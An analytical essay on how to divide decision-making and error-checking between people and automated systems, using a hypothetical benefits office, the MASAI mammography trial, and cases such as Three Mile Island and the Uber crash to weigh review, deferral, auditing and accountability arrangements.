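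Philosophers usually reserve "paradox" for apparently sound reasoning that ends in a contradiction, and none of these problems fits that definition. Bainbridge's looser definition requires only a statement that seems absurd and may be well founded. The narrower claim arguably qualifies, but it isn't very absurd, because a human inspectorate can't measure its own blind spots from its own verdicts either. Her other term, "irony", fits better, because she defined it as a result opposite to what would be expected. The benefits office replaces people's judgement because people make too many mistakes, and then needs people's judgement to find out how many mistakes the system makes. A manager who bought the system to avoid relying on that judgement would expect the opposite.

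## The case for keeping human judgement dominant

People who want human judgement to be dominant may want quite different arrangements. If people have to say what a system is for and find out how often it fails, that may seem a reason to keep them in charge of it. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's article on the AI Act, says humans should be "the final arbiter on how these systems are used", even in areas where AI exceeds human abilities. A person could fill that role by deciding how an office uses a model, without deciding any individual claims.

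### Four kinds of authority

Human judgement can be dominant in at least four ways. People may have the power to make the final decision in each case, set the system's purpose and thresholds, stop the system, or decide whether to use it at all. The AI Act already separates some of these powers. Those in Article 14, which Laux sets out in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), let an overseer set aside an output or interrupt the system, but not change its purpose.

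An office can keep one kind of authority and give up another. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office signs every letter, but the supplier chose the threshold of 0.6 and the contract forbids changing it. The office has kept the final decision on each letter but given up control of the threshold. Another office might send its letters unread while elected councillors set the threshold and review it every year. A night-shift technician might have the power to stop the letters but not to change them. The Amsterdam official who ended the Smart Check pilot used the power to decide whether the system would be used at all, which didn't require him to judge individual applications.

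The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. That is true for a claimant whose refusal letter a reviewer stops, but the choice of threshold can affect more people. If 500 claims a week score between 0.6 and 0.7, a person who raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 turns 500 payments a week into refusals, while reviewers with a hit rate of 30% correct only 60 errors a week.

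### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument for human control is that somebody must be answerable when a machine does harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. This principle works well for ordinary machines. The operator knows from the manual what to expect, so she answers for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.

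Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building had told the lift to stay away from that floor. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame any of them, and calls the result a responsibility gap.

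Matthias didn't think that having a person approve each decision would close the responsibility gap in general. He describes a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He calls having an expert confirm every diagnosis the "trivial solution", but says a clinic with such an expert wouldn't need the machine. This argument is slightly too strong, since an expert may still want a second opinion. Matthias also thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, and left the gap for moral practice and legislation to address.

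The gap is narrower in the benefits office. Its model stays fixed after training, so engineers can test the exact version that will decide claims. Nobody foresaw that the model would refuse the self-employed cleaner who proved her income with a tax return. But the manager knows, or could find out, that it gets about 200 claims a week wrong, and she chooses to run it anyway. Matthias would object that a statistic doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular error. He has a point, because the manager isn't to blame for the cleaner's rejected claim as a clerk who threw away her tax return would be. But the manager can still explain why the office uses the model, reverse the decision and pay compensation. Matthias himself mentions taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

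The need for someone to be answerable therefore mainly supports giving identifiable people the power to set thresholds, stop the system and decide whether to use it. It supports giving reviewers the last word only if they have real control. By Matthias's own principle, a reviewer who has 43 seconds per claim and can't open the documents knows too little to bear much responsibility.

### Purposes that conflict and change

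People disagree about what a benefit is for and how much worse a wrongful refusal is than an overpayment, and they sometimes change their minds. Somebody needs the authority to choose between the competing aims and to revise that choice later, which is a good reason for people to keep the power to set purposes and thresholds. They also need the power to stop the system, because if parliament raises the income limit, the model keeps applying the old one until somebody retrains it.

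Conflicting purposes are a weaker reason for giving caseworkers the final decision, and may even be a reason against it. If parliament considers wrongful refusals the worse mistake, but a caseworker refuses doubtful claims to protect the budget, she has replaced the public's purpose with her own. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices between job or loan applicants, whichever AI they used. Giving officials more discretion can reduce the legislature's control, although both are forms of human judgement.

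Defenders of giving caseworkers the final say could reply that caseworkers are often the first to notice when a rule no longer serves its purpose. That is probably true, but a caseworker who quietly corrects one claim leaves the rule in place for everyone else, so she also needs a way to report the problem to whoever can change it.

### A hearing by someone who can depart from the rule

Software that decided whether ill people qualified for a caregiver classed an amputee as having no foot problems. It had followed its rule exactly, so running it again would have produced the same answer. Only someone with the authority to override the result could have helped, which is why many people think that anyone harmed by a decision should be able to put their case to such a person. The GDPR gives some people this right. *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), in The Regulatory Review, recounts that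 a 2022 White House document said people should be able to choose a human alternative to automated systems "where appropriate".

The right to be heard is a reason to give a human the final decision, but only when someone asks for a hearing. Most people whose claims the office pays don't need one, and anyone who wants one can have it after the model has decided.

Appeals can also add errors. Of the 2,000 people refused each week, suppose 5% appeal, whether or not the refusal was right. Of these 100 people, 6 were wrongly refused. An appeals officer who judges 90% of cases correctly will reverse about 5 wrongful refusals and about 9 correct ones. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* makes this objection and warns that letting pupils appeal individual grades would tend to make the results more regressive. It argues instead for a right to complain that the system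 fails systematically, which it describes as a claim to be treated by "a well-calibrated instrument".

The cleaner could use such a right, because the office wrongly refuses about 80 self-employed people a week. The amputee might not be able to. If his situation comes up once a year, the system can be well calibrated and still be wrong about him, and no audit is likely to find the mistake. The 90% figure may also be too pessimistic for appeals that bring new evidence, since a valid tax return settles the question of income. A hearing seems worth the errors it causes when the claimant can supply a fact the system didn't have.

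Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the motives for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He argues against a general right to have a person in the loop and recommends involving people before, after and above the loop instead. He also wants better ways to contest automated decisions, so his conclusion conflicts less with the amputee's claim than it first appears to.

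In medicine, the person affected can make the final decision. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* considers the argument that a patient can always refuse a machine's recommendation. The right to refuse protects people from unwanted treatment, but it doesn't help someone whom a machine has denied treatment or money.

### The cost of overruling a better system

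A person who can overrule a good decision will sometimes do so. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital whose software, DocBot, diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while its doctors manage 80%. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 100 patients, only DocBot is right for 18 and only the doctor is right for 8. A doctor who always follows her own judgement gets ten more patients wrong than DocBot would. She improves on DocBot only if she overrules it for more patients in the group of 8 than in the group of 18, and she can't tell which group a patient is in.

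Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, cites research finding that HART, the Durham police tool, predicted reoffending more accurately than experienced officers. If so, officers who override it on instinct will probably misjudge more suspects. But accurate predictions don't settle how low someone's risk should be before the police offer them rehabilitation. People can set that threshold and still leave the predictions to HART.

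The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how much harm a human override can do. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a relief valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. A local journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

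The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act tried to prevent this kind of mistake by adding, according to Laux, that people shouldn't interfere where doing so "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance". The final Act doesn't contain this exception. It's hard to see how an overseer could have followed it, since people who make this mistake may believe they are reducing the risk, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

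People are biased too, as Amsterdam's analysis of its caseworkers showed. But letting a model make the final decision wouldn't necessarily help, because it can learn the same biases from people's past decisions.

### Moral crumple zones

Newspapers blamed Three Mile Island mainly on human error. Elish points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but chose not to shut down the reactor. Elish calls the operators a moral crumple zone because, as the people nearest the failure, they absorbed the blame and protected the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

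People with formal authority over an automated system are more likely to be blamed when it fails. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation, although software flies it most of the time. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. They reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known before the crash that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

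In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) reports that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly misclassified her, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's software had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver was looking down, allegedly at her phone, so she wasn't blameless. But the law held her liable and not Uber, which had designed the job of watching a car drive itself.

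An overseer with little real power can also reassure the public. In-Mind cites a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a person is involved, and suggests that even a purely symbolic role can have this effect. If doctors approve everything DocBot recommends, patients may trust it more even though its diagnoses are no better.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it hadn't delivered the dose. Investigators traced the fault to software, and the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the operators escaped blame partly because they couldn't see the malfunction, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage,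 mostly American, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does.

Defenders of human control can fairly reply that the people she describes have too little control. The remedy would be to give overseers better information and more time, or to hold managers and designers responsible for their own decisions. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* predicts that a doctor who makes the final decision may be held liable for an AI's bad advice, but that a hospital may share the liability if it deployed an untested tool, as may a developer that built a flawed one.

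### Better than people, or not at all

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) use the term "control problem" for the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to become complacent. They doubt that training or warnings can cure it. They would therefore keep decision tools out of most high-stakes uses unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. When a tool is that good, they think it probably won't matter much if people simply approve its recommendations.

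The arithmetic supports keeping human judgement dominant. If complacent reviewers approve everything, the office makes exactly as many errors as the model alone. An office whose unaided caseworkers would get 150 claims wrong should therefore reject a model that gets 200 wrong. Competent reviewers raise the number of model errors the office can tolerate only slightly. If they catch 30% of the errors and wrongly overturn 0.3% of the correct decisions, the model can make about 170 errors before the office does worse than its caseworkers would alone.

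It's less clear how good a tool has to be. Zerilli and colleagues often treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same standard, but a tool can be better than humans without being near perfect. One of their examples is a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for legal experts. The program was still wrong a quarter of the time. Its higher accuracy may justify using it instead of the experts, but it doesn't show that checking its answers is pointless.

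The result also depends on whom the office compares the model with. On claims from self-employed people, the benefits model may do no worse than the busy clerks it learned from, but much worse than a caseworker who has time to read the tax return. Zerilli and colleagues ask for a comparison with "a proficient human expert" and apply their rule to each part of a decision separately. This would probably rule out using the model for those claims, even if it performs well overall.

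They make an exception for tools that are obviously unreliable, because people stay alert when they don't trust a machine. They urge great caution, but such a tool might still be useful if it has information that people lack. The heart-sound experiment suggests that the exception is risky when a poor tool has a good reputation, because few participants noticed when an AI with a reported accuracy of 96% began to fail.

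Zerilli and colleagues also recommend dividing a decision so that software handles only the parts it does very well. Their example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which receives about 2 million injury claims a year and accepts about 96%. Under a 2018 plan, software would accept straightforward claims and pass the rest to staff, and only staff could decline a claim. If the software wrongly accepted a claim, the mistake would cost money but leave no injured person without help. In the benefits office, this arrangement would have sent the cleaner's claim to a caseworker, along with about 2,000 others each week.

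### When complete oversight isn't possible

The editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller, 2025), which grew out of a special issue on AI in the life sciences, argues that large neural networks and generative AI are becoming too complex for people to understand, and that complete oversight "may no longer be viable in certain contexts". It also argues that collaboration between people and AI, together with trustworthy design, can preserve accountability and safety. Holzinger told scilog, in *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, that he had proposed adding human intervention to AI about ten years earlier, when other researchers wanted to automate everything.

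Because the editorial is not an experiment, it is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of where oversight fails. Matthias had made a similar claim twenty years earlier. He thought supervision was impossible where a machine has better information than its operator or acts too fast, as when software controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. These limits mostly affect people's ability to make the final decision in each case. A building manager can't check every lift movement, but she can measure waiting times, change what the software optimises or switch it off.

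Those other powers can also become nominal. If the benefits office dismisses its caseworkers, it can still legally switch off the model, but nobody will be left to decide 10,000 claims a week. An office that wants a real choice about using the model has to keep some people who can do the work without it.

### Responsibility against explanation

Chiodo and colleagues sort human roles by how much a person's input can change the result. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine continue or halt it. In "endpoint action", the person makes one decision after the machine has finished its work, and that decision becomes the output. In "involved interaction", the person answers questions along the way, and the answers affect what the machine does next. A driver using a route planner might accept or reject a single route, choose from several, or help to plan each stage.

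Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction between person and machine because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, in effect replacing one large black box with several smaller ones. But the more often the person and the machine exchange information, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it.

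It can be hard to tell which answers caused a model's decision. Suppose a benefits model asks a caseworker 20 yes-or-no questions about a claim and then wrongly refuses it. If the questions are always the same, the office can run the claim 20 more times, changing one answer each time, to see which answer mattered. But two wrong answers may each have been enough to cause the refusal, so changing either one alone would make no difference. And if each answer determines the next question, changing an early one leads to questions the caseworker never answered.

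"Unavoidable" is still too strong. Chiodo and colleagues define the arrangements mathematically, but they argue for the trade-off in words, without proving it. If the model is a formula with four weights and one caseworker makes the final decision, the office can explain the score and also say who decided. The trade-off arises mainly when the model is opaque and its questions are the only way to see what it is doing. A signature at the end also shows only who acted last, and the Uber case suggests that this person may have had little control over the outcome.

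Chiodo and colleagues don't want courts to put all the blame on that person. They suggest borrowing from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos, in which several employers had exposed the same worker and nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Under a similar rule, the cleaner could receive compensation without a court first having to find a single culprit. But courts can estimate how long someone worked with asbestos, whereas they have no equally obvious way to measure how much a supplier, a manager and a caseworker each contributed to a wrongful refusal.

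## How to divide the checking between people and machines

Checking every decision a machine makes is tedious, and the people who do it may feel that it achieves little. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, on the AI's known weaknesses and, less usefully, on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The workshops recorded how people experienced the work, not how many wrong grades they caught. But the benefits office has to choose which decisions to check anyway, because its three reviewers can properly check only 1,440 of 10,000 a week. It also has to decide whether the reviewers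 see the model's answer first.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Under deferral, a system passes some cases to a person and decides the rest itself. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version for medical AI in which doctors accept the output when a clear success is likely, reject it when a failure is likely, and look closely only at borderline cases. In the benefits office, a claim still needs a decision after the output is rejected, so people would have to handle the likely failures as well as the borderline cases.

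Whether to defer depends on cost. Let q be the chance that the model is wrong about a claim, e the chance that a person would be wrong about it, C the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of the review. The office should send the claim to a person if

q·C > e·C + R.

Suppose a wrong decision does €400 of harm, a review costs €20, and a caseworker with the documents gets 5% of claims wrong. Deciding by hand then costs 0.05 × 400 + 20 = €40 on average, so the office should defer any claim the model has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong.

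To estimate q, the office might group past claims by score and count how often the model's decision differed from the clerks'. Suppose the decisions differed on 25% of claims scoring near 0.6 and 4% of claims scoring near 0.3. A claim that scores 0.58 has an expected cost of €100 if the model decides it, so it goes to a caseworker. The self-employed cleaner's claim scored 0.31, which gives an expected cost of €16, so the model decides it and wrongly refuses her.

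The formula is sound, but this estimate of q treats the clerks' mistakes as correct decisions. Based on the audit of documents, q is 20% for refusals of self-employed people. With that value, the expected cost is €80, and the rule would send all 400 of these claims to a caseworker each week. A deferral rule that relies on the model's confidence can't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, so the office has to find those another way.

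Software that reads mammograms makes confident mistakes too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. Some interval cancers may not be visible on the earlier mammogram, but a hospital that showed radiologists only the mammograms with the top score would give them no chance to find the visible ones that scored lower.

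Shojaei and colleagues describe a design for prostate scans that carries this risk. If the model is confident that a patient has no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis without a radiologist's review. Uncertain negatives and likely cancers go to radiologists. Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from this kind of sorting, which seems a modest gain if the confident negatives include missed cancers. New Zealand's plan for injury claims avoided this risk by leaving all refusals to staff.

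Two almost equally accurate models can also need different amounts of human work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the READY evaluation, in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. An office with 10,000 claims a week would have to review 960 more of them with the first system. The second system's confidence was probably a better guide to its mistakes, so a buyer should test this as well as accuracy.

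### How people handle deferred cases

The rule also needs a realistic value for e, because people may do worse on deferred cases than on the same cases without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found this in a study where the AI made several predictions about each patient but withheld some, and clinicians knew when it had done so. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the findings that were present. The study attributes the extra misses to how clinicians reacted to withheld predictions, rather than to a poor choice of which ones to withhold. Perhaps some took a withheld prediction to mean that there was probably nothing to find. Clinicians who were new to AI made worse decisions under this scheme, but those with AI experience did not, so training might help.

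*Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that a model tends to defer a disproportionate share of the types of case it rarely saw in training, so people get an unrepresentative mix. In a user study, this could make them worse at judging the common type. The paper also repeats an earlier objection that people are left to resolve the harder cases without the model's help.

If caseworkers got 15% of deferred claims wrong instead of 5%, a manual decision would cost 0.15 × 400 + 20 = €80. That is also the expected cost of letting the model refuse a self-employed person, so the office would gain nothing by deferring those claims. It should therefore measure e on the claims deferred to caseworkers.

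### Judging separately

A reviewer who hasn't seen the model's answer can't be swayed by it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a preset level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found that adding the AI as a third reader was better than conventional reading.

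The benefits office could do the same with the 400 self-employed people the model would refuse each week, 80 of them wrongly. A caseworker would decide each claim from the documents. If she gets 5% wrong and her mistakes are independent of the model's, she would correct 76 of the model's 80 errors and make 16 new ones. A second caseworker would settle the 92 claims on which she and the model disagree. In the 4 remaining errors, she and the model would agree on the wrong answer.

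In the heart-sound experiment, judging first didn't help the doctors, but they could still change their answers after seeing the AI's. Here the caseworker can't switch to the model's answer, because a colleague resolves the disagreement. But the method is too expensive to use on all 10,000 claims, and it won't help if the caseworker, like the model, tends to refuse people without payslips.

### The MASAI trial

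The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is some of the best evidence that dividing the work between people and machines can succeed. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries don't have enough radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara.

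*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial that used AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores below 10, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists knew the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists first looked at the images without these marks. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. A radiologist always made the final decision, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3.

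*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results after two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

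| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The researchers didn't measure the time saved, but at 50 readings an hour it would be nearly 1,000 hours.

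The trial's main aim was to show that the new procedure wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its aim. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the count, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cases. According to The ASCO Post, the data are compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

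The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found more than two years later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer also raises the share of cancers found at screening. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade and none were of the lowest grade, which makes overdiagnosis less of a worry but doesn't rule it out.

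### Why MASAI succeeded

MASAI changed several things at once, so the trial can't show which mattered. One likely reason for its success is that the second reading went to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women, mammograms with a score of 10 made up 7% of the AI group's total but contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. About one in 14 women with that score had cancer. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,000 mammograms.

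The scores also gave radiologists good reason to change how suspicious they had to be before recalling someone. People tend to miss rare targets, but a radiologist who knows that one in 14 women on her list has cancer is no longer looking for something very rare. Lång and colleagues planned to use this bias that AI introduces, hoping that radiologists would miss fewer cancers in high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

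Many pairings fail because people have to find rare mistakes in a machine's answers. MASAI's radiologists instead looked for cancer, which they already knew how to do, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combinations work best where people are good at the task themselves. The radiologists also had the image in front of them, so they could quickly check a mark on it. They read every mammogram, including those with low scores, so a radiologist still had one chance to catch a confident mistake by the software.

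The trial took place at one centre with one type of mammography machine and one AI system. The software seems to have worked properly throughout, so the result doesn't show how radiologists would cope if it started to fail. Lång and colleagues warn that people could come to rely too much on the AI.

### Auditing decisions that nobody flagged

Unlike MASAI, most schemes leave many decisions that no person has looked at. Auditors can check a random sample of these. If a share p of the decisions is wrong, each randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this probability has to fall to 5%:

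(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If 2% of decisions are wrong, the office needs to check 149 claims, which takes about 12 hours at five minutes each. If 0.1% are wrong, it needs 2,995, or about 250 hours. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of a large pool, so it's best to spread the larger audit over several months.

Auditors also miss errors. If they recognise only 60% of them, the errors they can find make up 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% of decisions, and the sample has to grow to 249 claims. With 149 claims, they would have an 83% chance of finding an error instead of 95%. Finding no errors in 149 claims means the error rate is probably below 2% only if auditors recognise every error they see.

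As in the earlier audit, it helps to sample refusals separately. A random sample of 149 refusals would include about 30 of self-employed people, with about 6 errors, and the other 119 would contain about 3 errors. The office could notice the cleaner's problem within a week or two and use a better value of q in its deferral rule, although some refusal letters will have gone out by then.

### Planting errors

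An office can measure its reviewers' hit rate by slipping claims it knows were wrongly decided into their work. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true hit rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. Three reviewers who each get ten planted errors a week would see 100 in just over three weeks. A reviewer who checks 480 claims a week normally sees about ten wrong decisions, so the planted errors would double that number and might make her less likely to miss the real ones.

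Planted errors can also show why a reviewer missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who missed silent defects often ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, or misread evidence of it. In an earlier part of the study, users recognised these lapses only afterwards. A benefits reviewer might check that the names and dates match without opening the tax return. If the office tells her about a planted error soon after she misses it, she can see which check would have found it.

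The office can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so a high detection rate may make reviewers seem more reliable than they are. Bainbridge warned against artificial failures, and reviewers who feel tricked may well become less cooperative. It seems wise to tell them about the planted errors and not to punish them for missing any. The software must remove every planted claim before it can lead to a real letter.

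### Looking at the totals

Gaube and colleagues describe a systemic layer of oversight. At the benefits office, an analyst could provide it by comparing each week's refusals by group with audit results, appeals and the share of planted errors caught. She needs access to claim files and training records, and enough time to investigate, because a sudden rise in refusals could come from the model, a new form or a change in who is applying.

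The analyst will still miss a pattern if nobody records the characteristic behind it. If the office doesn't note whether claimants are self-employed, the analyst will see the average error rate of 6% for all refusals but not the 20% rate among self-employed people.

### Laux's principles of distrust

All these arrangements depend on people who may lack the skill to oversee a system or have reasons not to do it properly. Laux treats both as problems of institutional design in his 2023 paper on institutionalised distrust. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers, such as auditors, who can only correct it afterwards. He takes from democratic theory the idea that people have better reason to trust institutions designed on the assumption that officials may fail or abuse their power, and he derives six principles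 from it, mainly for the public sector.

The first is justification, which requires an institution to give reasons for using a system and, ideally, evidence that its overseers are competent. Laux sees much merit in Green's proposal to test oversight beforehand, but he warns that written reports can make things seem certain when people disagree about what is fair.

Periodical mandates limit how long an auditor serves, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired may go easy on the developer. But frequent replacement wastes experience, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of skill.

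Collective decisions make it harder for one careless or corrupt overseer to determine the result. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm certain identifications may serve this purpose. If the aim is better judgement, Laux recommends adding a third person, because combining only two people's views almost always helps little. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. But Laux notes that groups can amplify their members' errors.

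In "limited competence of institutions", "competence" means powers, not skills. No overseer should be able to expand its authority unchecked, so auditors check first-degree overseers, and other equally skilled bodies check the auditors. Justiciability and accountability mean that people affected by a decision can appeal or go to court, and that negligent overseers may be liable. Transparency requires the institution to disclose whether a person is really involved, whether overseers use AI themselves, and how well the overseers perform in tests.

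Laux expects the principles to be more reliable against bad incentives than against lack of skill. This seems right, because rotation might make an auditor more willing to report a faulty model but won't help her recognise one. He also acknowledges that the principles can conflict. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test them, so an office that adopts them still has to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

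### A complete scheme for the benefits office

Parliament decides who is eligible. The elected councillors responsible for the benefits office state its purpose, decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than an overpayment, and set the model's threshold. Before doing so, they hear from claimants and publish the reasons for using the model along with the test results. They review the decision every year. The work is then divided as follows:

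| Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors | Published error rates and costs | Set the purpose and threshold, and decide whether to use the model |
| Two reviewers | Self-employed people's claims that the model would refuse, and any claim with an alarm | Decide those claims |
| One auditor | Random decisions that nobody flagged | Correct errors and suspend automatic refusals |
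| An analyst | Weekly totals, claim files and training records | Investigate patterns and propose changes |
| An appeals officer | Any refusal that a claimant contests | Reverse the decision |

The reviewers judge the 400 claims from self-employed people without seeing the score. As before, they disagree with the model on about 92, and the second reviewer settles those. If each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, about 9 errors remain instead of 80.

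The other 9,600 decisions contain 120 errors. An automated monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% flags about 298 claims, including some close to the threshold. The reviewers check these before any letter goes out, and about 27 errors remain. The weekly total falls from 200 errors to about 36, and the work takes 66 of the two reviewers' 80 hours.

That result depends on a very good monitor. If it catches only 25% of errors and flags 4% of correct decisions, as a typical language model might, about 120 errors remain and the work takes 75 hours. That is still slightly better than caseworkers who get 150 claims wrong on their own. The reviewers' error rate may also exceed 5% on difficult claims, so the office plants errors to measure it.

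The auditor used to be the office's third reviewer. She now reports to the councillors instead of the office's manager, and someone else takes over after a year. Each week she checks 149 refusals and 149 payments that nobody flagged, which takes about 25 hours. If 2% of either group were wrong, she would very probably find an error in the first week. After 20 weeks she has checked 2,980 of each, almost enough to detect an error rate of 0.1%. If parliament raises the income limit and nobody updates the model, she could find about 20 wrongful refusals in her next sample, even though a drift test would detect nothing.

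With the good monitor, the auditor would normally find a wrongful refusal only once every two or three weeks. If she finds five in one week, she can suspend automatic refusals without asking the manager. Payments continue, because claimants need the money. The manager can stop the whole system in an emergency, but only the councillors can allow it to restart, and they must publish an explanation first.

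If the auditor suspended the model, people would have to decide roughly 2,000 claims a week, which would take 167 hours. The two reviewers and the auditor have only 120 hours between them, so the office needs an agreement to borrow trained caseworkers from elsewhere. Without one, stopping the model would leave hundreds of claimants waiting, and the auditor might hesitate to do it when it's needed.
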